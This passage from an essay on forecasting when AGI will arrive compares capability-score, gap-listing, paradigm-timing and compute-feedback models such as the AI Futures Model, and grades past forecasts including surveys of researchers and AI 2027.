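| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

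The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. At that pace, it would gain the remaining 43 points by early 2029. But 23 of those points belong to memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, none of which improved, so a forecaster who projects each ability separately gets no date. Working memory did improve, but by only two points, and at that rate it would not reach full marks until late 2032.

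Memory storage here means keeping new information from recent experience, such as an address someone mentioned that morning. Developers work around its absence by giving models very large context windows, which hold all the text a model can consider at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

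METR's time horizons can help test that claim. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, yet GPT-5's horizon was about sixty times as long, so models didn't need this ability to get from minutes to hours. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, horizons should become harder to extend once tasks take several days. Almost all of the projected growth from 16 hours to a working year is in that range.

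The total itself depends on several choices that could reasonably have gone the other way:

- **Weights.** *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of the total. A system with perfect marks on everything else and none on that would score 50%.
- **Test conditions.** *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that testers have discretion over how to treat memory. An assistant that saves notes to a file might recall this morning's address, and if the tester allows notes, its score could rise without any change to the model.
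- **Adding up.** Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that its weakest parts hold back, but adding the scores lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. If we multiplied the ten scores instead, both models would get zero.

"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would still be severely limited, and recommends reporting the whole profile of scores. It also acknowledges that the total score doesn't directly predict automation. The score includes a point for keeping a musical beat and another for moving a mouse pointer quickly, so AI could probably do most cognitive work as well as skilled humans before it scored 100%.

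There seem to be no official scores for later models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 scores. Newer models would presumably do better, but some of the most dramatic recent progress would barely raise their totals. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC-AGI under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven points out of ten, so full marks in that category would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%.

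### Benchmarks plus gaps

A forecaster who knows which abilities are missing can try to estimate how long each will take. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, do this for a "superhuman coder", a milestone narrower than AGI. Such a system does all the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its compute.

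Lifland and Jurkovic begin with RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks. The median human expert scored 0.66 after eight hours of work, and the best AI at the time scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic count the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. They fit a logistic curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, and the curve reaches 1.5 in 2026. Changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves that date by about half a year.

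An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still fall short of a superhuman coder, so the forecast lists the capabilities it would probably lack. Because each milestone includes all the earlier ones, the times between them add up. The table gives these times in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with separate estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

| Gap | Lifland's median (80% range) | FutureSearch's median |
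|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 (2 to 144) | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about three and a half years and FutureSearch's to just over six. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up research along the way. In April 2025 it gave a median date of 2028 with Lifland's inputs and 2032 with FutureSearch's. A month later, after feedback, Lifland's median moved to 2030, with a 10% chance of a date after 2095.

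The authors had trend data for time horizons and costs, and say they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. The last row, which covers whatever nobody has thought of, is the hardest to defend. Lifland's range leaves only a 10% chance that the whole row takes more than two and a half years at the 2024 pace. Someone who agrees with LeCun would put a new paradigm in that row and might allow decades for it. Continual learning, the first problem on Hassabis's list, also has no row of its own.

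People often discover the next obstacle only after clearing the one before it, so there is reason to expect lists like this to be too short. One could check this by taking old lists of what AI lacked and counting the obstacles that turned up later. Without such evidence, the method makes a disagreement about missing abilities explicit but can't settle it.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, but argues that AGI could still be near. He asks how much of today's technology AGI will use. If LeCun is right, AGI will keep deep learning but replace the transformer, so it needs one more advance as large as the transformer was in 2017. Nine years have passed without such an advance, so the Lindy rule gives a 50% chance of one within the next nine years and a 3/(9 + 3), or 25%,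 chance within three. If AGI instead needs an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

He adds that people who expect language models to suffice think AGI will take about three to five years. The comparison is uneven, because that range is his 25% point but presumably their middle estimate, and his own middle estimates are nine and sixteen years. But his more modest conclusion still follows, that someone who is sure AGI needs a new paradigm shouldn't dismiss the possibility that it comes within a few years.

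The 25% also includes advances of that size that might not supply what is missing. If only half of such advances would supply it, useful ones arrive half as often. This has the same effect as halving the time allowed, so the chance within three years falls to 1.5/(9 + 1.5), or 14%.

In 2018, a year after the transformer, the Lindy rule would have given an 8/9 chance of a comparable advance by 2026, but Alexander's own list shows none. This doesn't refute the rule, which can be reasonable at a typical moment and still do badly just after a breakthrough. On the same list, three advances at least as large as the transformer followed the first neural networks of the 1950s, over about seventy years. If such advances arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of another within three years is about 12%.

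New paradigms also depend on earlier work. Mitchell notes that deep neural networks had existed since the 1970s, but needed huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods before they could solve many hard problems. Researchers introduced attention, the transformer's central mechanism, three years before the transformer. The next paradigm may also be in the literature already, in which case the wait could be shorter than a count of past breakthroughs suggests.

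Alexander argues that as advances get harder, growth in the number of researchers usually keeps the time between them about constant, and that the AI field has grown unusually fast. Moore's law fits that pattern, since growing research effort kept its pace roughly steady. But the added effort has to go to the right problem. Alexander himself says that frontier companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If most new researchers and compute go into language models, the total is a poor measure of the effort to find a replacement. TechSpot quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who contributed to AAAI's report, criticising vast investment in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the systems.

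Alexander also expects AI to speed up the search. So far, the evidence of faster research comes mostly from well-specified tasks, and finding a new paradigm isn't one. AI might help more by finding connections that people have missed. In the 1960s Robert Gallager published a method for decoding messages, and about twenty years later Judea Pearl reinvented it for reasoning with probabilities. A system that had read both literatures might have connected the two, which more computing power wouldn't have done.

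**Would existing compute speed up adoption?** It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander says that most of this time was spent scaling up, and that a company could now give a promising new method enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. If a new paradigm needs no time to develop, the Lindy rule gives a 10/19, or 53%, chance of having one in full use by 2036. If it needs five years, someone has to find it by 2031, and the chance falls to 5/14, or 36%.

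Large computing clusters should remove much, though perhaps not all, of that delay. Some of the five years went into developing the training methods behind chatbots, which Alexander lists as a separate advance. A method that learns by acting in the physical world might lack experience rather than compute. AAAI considers it an open question whether simulations can be realistic enough to replace most of that experience.

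Alexander finally argues that forecasters should extrapolate from language models even if these models eventually stall, because a new paradigm would start where they stopped and improve at the same rate. Something like this happened with reasoning models in 2024, but developers built those on top of existing language models, so the new models kept all the old ones' abilities. A replacement for the transformer might have to relearn most of those abilities, and could be less capable than transformers for its first years.

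## Forecasting models that combine effort and capability

Even if the current direction of research leads to AGI, a forecaster can't project effort and capability separately, because AI now does some of the research that improves AI. Several models represent this as a feedback loop in which more capable AI automates more of the research, and the automated work counts as extra effort. To forecast when AGI will arrive, the modeller also has to decide how capable AI is today and how capable it must become.

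### Starting from a compute requirement

Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch's GATE base the compute AGI requires on comparisons with the brain, as Cotra did. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both models divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. The share of tasks automated so far and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers determine total research effort. An idea-production equation converts that effort into gains in software efficiency. Better software and larger training runs raise effective compute, so AI can automate more tasks in the next round.

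In the simplest case, automating a fraction *f* of the work makes research 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, as in the earlier calculation for Claude's 26%. Research is 1.25 times as fast at 20% automation, twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%, so the loop adds little at first and a great deal near full automation.

Newer data on compute and algorithms have moved the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE gives 2034 with its median inputs. This method makes little use of measured capability, mainly to estimate how much research AI can already do, as Crox did.

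### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues used METR's time horizons in place of the comparison with the brain, and made the automated coder their first milestone.

Models that combine effort and capability start by plotting time horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time. If spending on compute slows, each later doubling of the horizon takes longer. Lifland expects this to happen, and told Daniel Filan in *50* (2026), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, that neither compute nor research staff can keep growing at recent rates for many more years.

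The modellers then choose the time horizon at which a company could do without human coders. Kokotajlo originally chose three years, at 80% success, and Lifland about 125 years. One commenter on the December post called both figures complete overkill. Another defended a very long horizon as an allowance for tacit knowledge, which employees have but nobody has written down. The model uses time horizons only to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder needs, by extending the trend to the chosen horizon.

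That extension also depends on whether successive doublings get easier. Lifland thinks they do, for two reasons. He expects AI eventually to beat people at tasks of every length, which would require an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, because an AI that can manage a century of work already knows how to plan and correct its mistakes.

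We can't infer from the first reason when the trend should start to bend. Kokotajlo accepts that the horizon could also grow exponentially for a long time and then suddenly jump to infinity. As a sign of the change, Lifland expects a model's success rate to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, but when he spoke to Filan he thought this was perhaps not happening yet. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo leaned against counting that as support, because progress on other benchmarks also sped up and companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same pace.

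The table shows how much this choice matters. It starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, assumes the first doubling takes four months, and gives the wait in months. (The AI Futures Model shrinks the effective compute each doubling needs, not the months it takes, so these figures are a simplification.)

| Each doubling takes | One working year | Three working years | 125 working years | Infinite horizon |
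|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 37 | 44 | 65 | never |
| 5% less time than the last | 30 | 34 | 45 | 80 |
| 10% less | 25 | 27 | 33 | 40 |
| 20% less | 18 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

If doublings don't get easier, requiring a horizon of 125 years instead of one year delays the automated coder by 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is eight months, so the required horizon matters little to a forecaster who is confident that doublings get much easier.

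The last part of the model is the feedback from AI labour to research. As effective compute rises, AI automates a growing share of coding tasks. Adding coders in parallel brings diminishing returns, so the model raises total coding labour to a power of about 0.5. A hundred times the labour therefore counts as about ten times as much. Coders also need compute for experiments, and the modellers are very unsure how much this limits them. Their 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

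The model multiplies the resulting rate of experiments by "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It assumes that a top human researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median researcher does. After the automated coder arrives, improvements in AI's research taste drive most of further acceleration. The model then gives rough dates for more general milestones, including an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI as defined here.

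### titotal's critique

The project's earlier model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. The blogger titotal objected that the modellers had chosen the shape of the model's time-horizon curve by hand, and that the date it forecast barely depended on how capable AI was at the start.

The second objection is that this calculation depends heavily on the measured doubling time but very little on the measured horizon. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total. An AI that started with a horizon of one minute would reach a horizon of one working year in 33 months, eight months after one that started from Mythos's 3.1 hours. With ordinary exponential growth, it would be 30 months behind.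 Even an AI that started with a horizon of one microsecond would reach a working year within 40 months.

Lifland's own account largely supports titotal's first objection. He told Filan that he had given 45% to a curve in which each doubling is easier than the last, 45% to a plain exponential and 10% to slower growth. He thought the first curve was probably right, but he gave the first two equal weight because he knew of little empirical support for it and many people disagreed.

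Lifland accepts some of titotal's points and changed the model to address them, but he thinks the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. For the new model, he first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He then chose the curve that best matched those answers, with some weight on fitting past data. This makes it harder to steer the model towards a favoured date, but the curve's shape still comes mostly from intuition. Lifland now puts a 90% probability on successive doublings of task length getting easier, though how much easier varies widely across his simulations.

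### What moved the dates

The table shows each forecaster's median after he adjusted the model's output for factors the model leaves out. A superhuman coder is harder to achieve than an automated coder, so the delay between the first two rows is larger than it looks.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
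| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Corrections to the model caused most of the forecast's delay in December. With Lifland's median inputs and the assumption that each doubling is easier than the last, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from predicting a smaller speed-up from AI before that milestone. The old model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The modellers hadn't noticed this assumption, which ignores diminishing returns to research. A bug also exaggerated how much partly capable AI would help. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the compute that experiments need. The remaining year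 came from revised inputs, but only about 0.6 of that year was due to measured time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

The forecast dates moved earlier in April 2026, this time largely because of new measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added METR's enlarged task set and results for three more models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a change that reflects his judgment about what the measurements mean.

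On the rough assumption of exponential growth with eleven doublings to go, the faster doubling time brings the date forward by about 16 months, and the lower requirement by another six. Lifland's median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update lists no change to his required horizon. But estimating the current doubling time also takes some judgment, since the estimate depends on where the trend starts.

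In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder and reported only slightly earlier dates. It also clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't allow for governments or companies slowing it down. It had posted no further timelines update by late November, but 凤凰网 reported that the project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which suggests that it has changed its dates again because of METR's findings at Anthropic.

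These are mostly dates for automating coding, and AGI would come later. Before the April update, Lifland told Filan that his median was about 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts. His median for the time between them was only about 15 months. This is shorter than the gap between the two dates because medians don't generally add up when both waits have a small chance of being very long.

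### Coding speed-up and revenue

One of the two new methods uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The forecaster subtracts 1, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August, with the remainder doubling every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

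The full model gives an earlier date because it also accounts for AI speeding up research before then. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August post quotes the project's website as giving a median of October 2027 for the uplift method, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031.

The forecasters prefer this method because they disagree less about the uplift an automated coder would provide. Raising the required uplift from 20 times to 32, the full model's median figure, adds less than four months. The date depends more on the estimate of present uplift. Starting from 1.04 times, a figure from a METR study that Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower limit, would move the date to 2030. Starting from the 4 times that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey would move it to autumn 2027.

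Even a large speed-up may not show that a company no longer needs programmers. In the simple formula, a speed-up of 20 times means that AI has automated 95% of the work. If people must still do the other 5%, a company that fires them can't finish anything. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem by using an S-curve for automation that levels off at 105%, so AI can eventually do every coding task. There is good reason to allow full automation, but the choice of 105% seems fairly arbitrary, and it affects how quickly the last tasks are automated.

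The other new method grew out of a simpler check on revenue. In December the modellers put the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1 times annually. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold in six years, reaching $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. If revenue only tripled each year, it would take until 2033, and if it doubled, until 2038. The modellers admit the calculation is somewhat silly, since growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off. They give it some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work. Erdil made a similar calculation but assumed that growth would slow as revenue rose, and estimated that full automation was decades away.

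The August version ties the leading company's revenue to capability instead of time. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about tenfold a year at the index's recent pace. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow and use a current rate of five to seven times a year. They then guess how much revenue the leading company will have when the automated coder arrives. Readers of the post pointed out that competition can hold revenue down while AI improves, and that trial projects or financing from suppliers can raise revenue even when AI hasn't improved.

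Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not independent, because each sets only the effective compute required and all three rely on the same projection of its growth. The same people also chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

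### What the mathematics adds

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its developers describe many of the values as intuitive guesses. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing one of them, the rate at which doublings get easier, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found a smaller range in his test. When he used a purely exponential trend and left his other inputs unchanged, the December model forecast the automated coder for 2034, five years later than with his usual settings. When he also used a four-month doubling time, the forecast was 2030.

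Kwa built a model with eight parameters and no time horizons. Like the AI Futures Model, it leaves out AI's effects on the wider economy, which GATE includes. He assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research work in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year. At those rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. He also guesses that raising the automated share of research from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

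If we leave out feedback, those figures put the time from 37.5% to 99% automation at about three years if automation is easy and more than eight if it is hard, which gives dates from 2029 to 2034. Kwa's full model, which includes both the feedback and a later slowdown in compute and hiring, has a median in 2032. That date therefore depends mostly on the growth of effective compute and the amount that automation requires, which Kwa also names as the main uncertainties. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact year.

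Kwa takes the similar results as a sign that the larger model's conclusions also hold in a simpler model. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Much of what sceptics believe falls under that exception. Someone who agrees with LeCun, for example, expects progress in language models to stall, and neither model estimates how likely that is.

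*AI 2027* gives some support to the suspicion that the equations merely restate their authors' beliefs. Lifland told Filan that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AGI when they began writing, and that moving the scenario to another year would have taken a lot of work. The forecasts published with the scenario mainly explained the authors' reasoning and had only a limited effect on the story. The authors also adjust their models' results by hand. In December, Kokotajlo added a year to his model's date for the automated coder, and Lifland added about a year and a half to his.

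But the models have changed the minds of the people who built them. Kokotajlo wrote in December that his intuition still favoured earlier dates, but that he had mostly followed the model instead. Equations also help to expose errors like the mistake about diminishing returns. Someone who relied on a feeling that AI would soon accelerate research could have made the same assumption without anyone being able to find it. Correcting the old model changed its forecast date by more than any measurement has since.

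The usual way to test such a model's predictions is to run it on old data and compare the results with what happened next. METR's Kwa doubts this is feasible here. AI automated very little AI research before 2025, so old data contain almost no examples of the feedback these models were built to predict.

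## How past forecasts of each kind have turned out

Past data can't show how well a model predicts AI doing AI research, but simpler forecasting rules have decades of results in other fields. One large comparison comes close to testing whether effort or elapsed time better predicts progress.

### Effort and time in other technologies

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total made so far, doubles. Economists often use cumulative production as a rough measure of the effort put into a technology. Moore's law, in its general form, is the claim that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of how much is produced. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two rules and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar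 panels, aluminium and beer.

They used hindcasting. For each technology, they picked a past year, fitted every rule to the figures from before that year, and forecast the cost in later years, for which they already knew the actual cost. Their records covered between 10 and 39 years.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was not far behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Errors were also larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that household solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected to be wrong by a factor of two for 2020, which gave a range of 3 to 12 cents, and by a factor of about five for 2030, which gave a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

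The two rules did about equally well because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every industry. If cumulative production grows as e^(*gt*) and cost falls as e^(−*mt*), then

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−*m*/*g*)

which is Wright's law again. Suppose production to date doubles every three years and cost halves every six. Each doubling of production then comes with a 29% fall in cost, and a forecaster gets the same answer from the calendar as from the production figures. The rules give different answers only when the growth of production changes. If solar production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under Wright's law and at the old rate under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases like that to tell which rule was right.

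AI forecasters have the same problem. Compute and capability have both grown roughly exponentially, so it is hard to tell whether capability tracks compute or just the passage of time.

The test also supplied Wright's law with actual production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The law predicts cost at a given level of production, so forecasting the cost in a given year requires forecasting production too. Cotra's biological anchors went wrong at the equivalent step, because effective compute grew much faster than she had expected.

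Complicated models can forecast badly even when they fit past data well. One of the six rules, which combined cumulative production with time, had a good fit, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison. This is less of a danger for the AI Futures Model, whose developers set many values by judgment instead of fitting them to data, though their judgment can also be wrong.

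These findings may not apply to all kinds of progress. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same rules to 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017 and got mixed results, with much more disagreement between the rules than there had been for individual products. Nagy and colleagues were also forecasting product costs, which anyone could look up, whereas a forecaster of AGI has to say what level of capability would count as AGI.

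Still, forecasts based on trends seem to do better than those based on what forecasters find exciting. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies chosen by MIT's *Technology Review* and found that the magazine had forecast poorly, probably because it emphasised advances in science. The paper recommends watching rates of improvement in components such as computer chips.

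### Early dates for AGI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed. If people in every decade predict "about twenty years", their prediction is weak evidence of how close human-level AI is. Hanson's estimate from the same year was at least a century, so not everyone erred towards optimism.

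Two early forecasts that relied on growth in computing look better. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, read the book in 2001 and accepted its claims that computing power and the world's data would grow exponentially for at least a few decades. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, this led him in late 2011 to put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, barring something like a nuclear war. He based this estimate mostly on what would go into AI research, rather than on what AI could do at the time.

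Legg was still giving the same odds in March 2024. His forecast was an ordinary opinion by then, but according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), people had considered it wildly optimistic when most expected AGI to take 50 to 100 years, if it came at all.

Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 both in 2011 and twelve years later, but his view may have changed in between. If he had thought in 2011 that AGI was equally likely to arrive each year until it did, a 50% chance over 17 years would have meant about 4% a year, and with five years left the chance would have fallen to 18%. He must either have thought AGI was much more likely to arrive late in the period or have raised his estimate as AI improved. His target may also have become easier. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that the 50% now refers to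 an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and that he expects AI with the full range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements, three to six years later.

### Four surveys of researchers

AI researchers have answered the same question about high-level machine intelligence in four surveys since 2016. They gave their own judgments and were not asked to use any particular evidence. The dates come from Portfolio.

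| Survey | Date of 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

(For 2022, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a wait of 37 years, which matches the table, while Grace and colleagues later described the 2023 date as 13 years earlier, which implies 2060.)

The date hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 17 years in about two and a half, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. If researchers had been using all the available evidence, the direction of their next change should have been unpredictable. All three changes were towards earlier dates, which suggests that researchers adjust too slowly, but three changes in random directions would all go the same way a quarter of the time. The samples also differ. Only 10% of those invited to the latest survey replied, and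 its organisers think it under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences used for recruitment.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the move to earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which they describe as independent, all show it. But survey respondents and market traders see the same new AI systems and read the same news about them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

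We can't score the AGI dates yet, but the 2016 survey also asked researchers about 32 nearer milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened by early 2023 and concluded that, on the broadest summary, the researchers had got the pace "just right".

They did much worse on mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take years. If the proof holds, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

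### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some recent forecasts gave numbers for a fixed date, which makes them easier to score. A survey at the end of 2024 collected predictions about the state of AI a year later from 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
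|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting score on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 72%, so later respondents had an easier job.)

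The benchmark forecasts were good, and many of the respondents who explained themselves had extrapolated from earlier scores. For revenue, extrapolation gave too low a forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but correcting it to $6.4 billion and assuming that revenue would triple still gives only $19 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she too underestimated revenue by far, and that she somewhat overestimated AI's benchmark performance.

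Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those with later dates predicted a year of benchmark results slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily be chance, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's view of AGI. Epoch AI uses Lifland and Erdil as examples to explain why we shouldn't expect such results to favor one view. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks high scores bring AGI close and the other doesn't.

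Todd reviewed the eighteen months up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so by less. Much of his evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, of which he is a member. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

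The panel's forecasts are judgments too, though members can use whatever trends they like. Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. He says his main mistake in early 2025 was to hedge because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Over eighteen months, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 23-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows sixfold. A forecaster who compromises by predicting about twelvefold growth will be wrong by a factor of two whichever trend continues.

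He got some slower-moving things right. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the frontier companies at the end of 2026 may even turn out too high.

Company leaders have the best record in Todd's review. He says they were a little too optimistic, but that anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Four of the five prominent claims it had settled by September 2026 had failed, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

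The Ledger and Todd conflict partly because they score claims differently. A claim that comes true a year late is a miss on the Ledger but a near miss for Todd. Musk's claim is harder to excuse this way. The Ledger is also an anonymous site that deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general. Todd gives no count of leaders' claims to support his rule. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the following year, provides a larger but different sample. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. It's hard to say whether that is a good record without a probability for each prediction.

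All of Todd's comparisons cover the same short period, when AI improved faster than its long-run trend. If one cause sped up progress across the board, a dozen forecasts that were too slow should count as closer to one error than twelve. In other periods, people predicted progress that was too fast. Between 2017 and 2022, for example, companies made extremely optimistic promises about fully self-driving cars, and some have since given up.

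### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* relied on all three kinds of evidence. It projected growth in compute, extrapolated time horizons and filled the gaps with judgment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numbers for 2025 and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary estimate in July 2026, based on more data, raised this to 75%.

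In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from about the end of 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume that the percentage stays constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a further delay of several months because of slower growth in compute and staff.

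The average conceals large differences:

- **Compute** was mostly on schedule, although they doubted that any company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in February 2025.
- **Revenue** was slightly ahead. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **SWE-bench Verified** was far behind. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%.
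- **Time horizons** were at 104% of the pace in the project's model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph it had published, which contained an error.
- **The speed-up of AI research** was behind, mainly because the authors had overestimated where it stood at the beginning.

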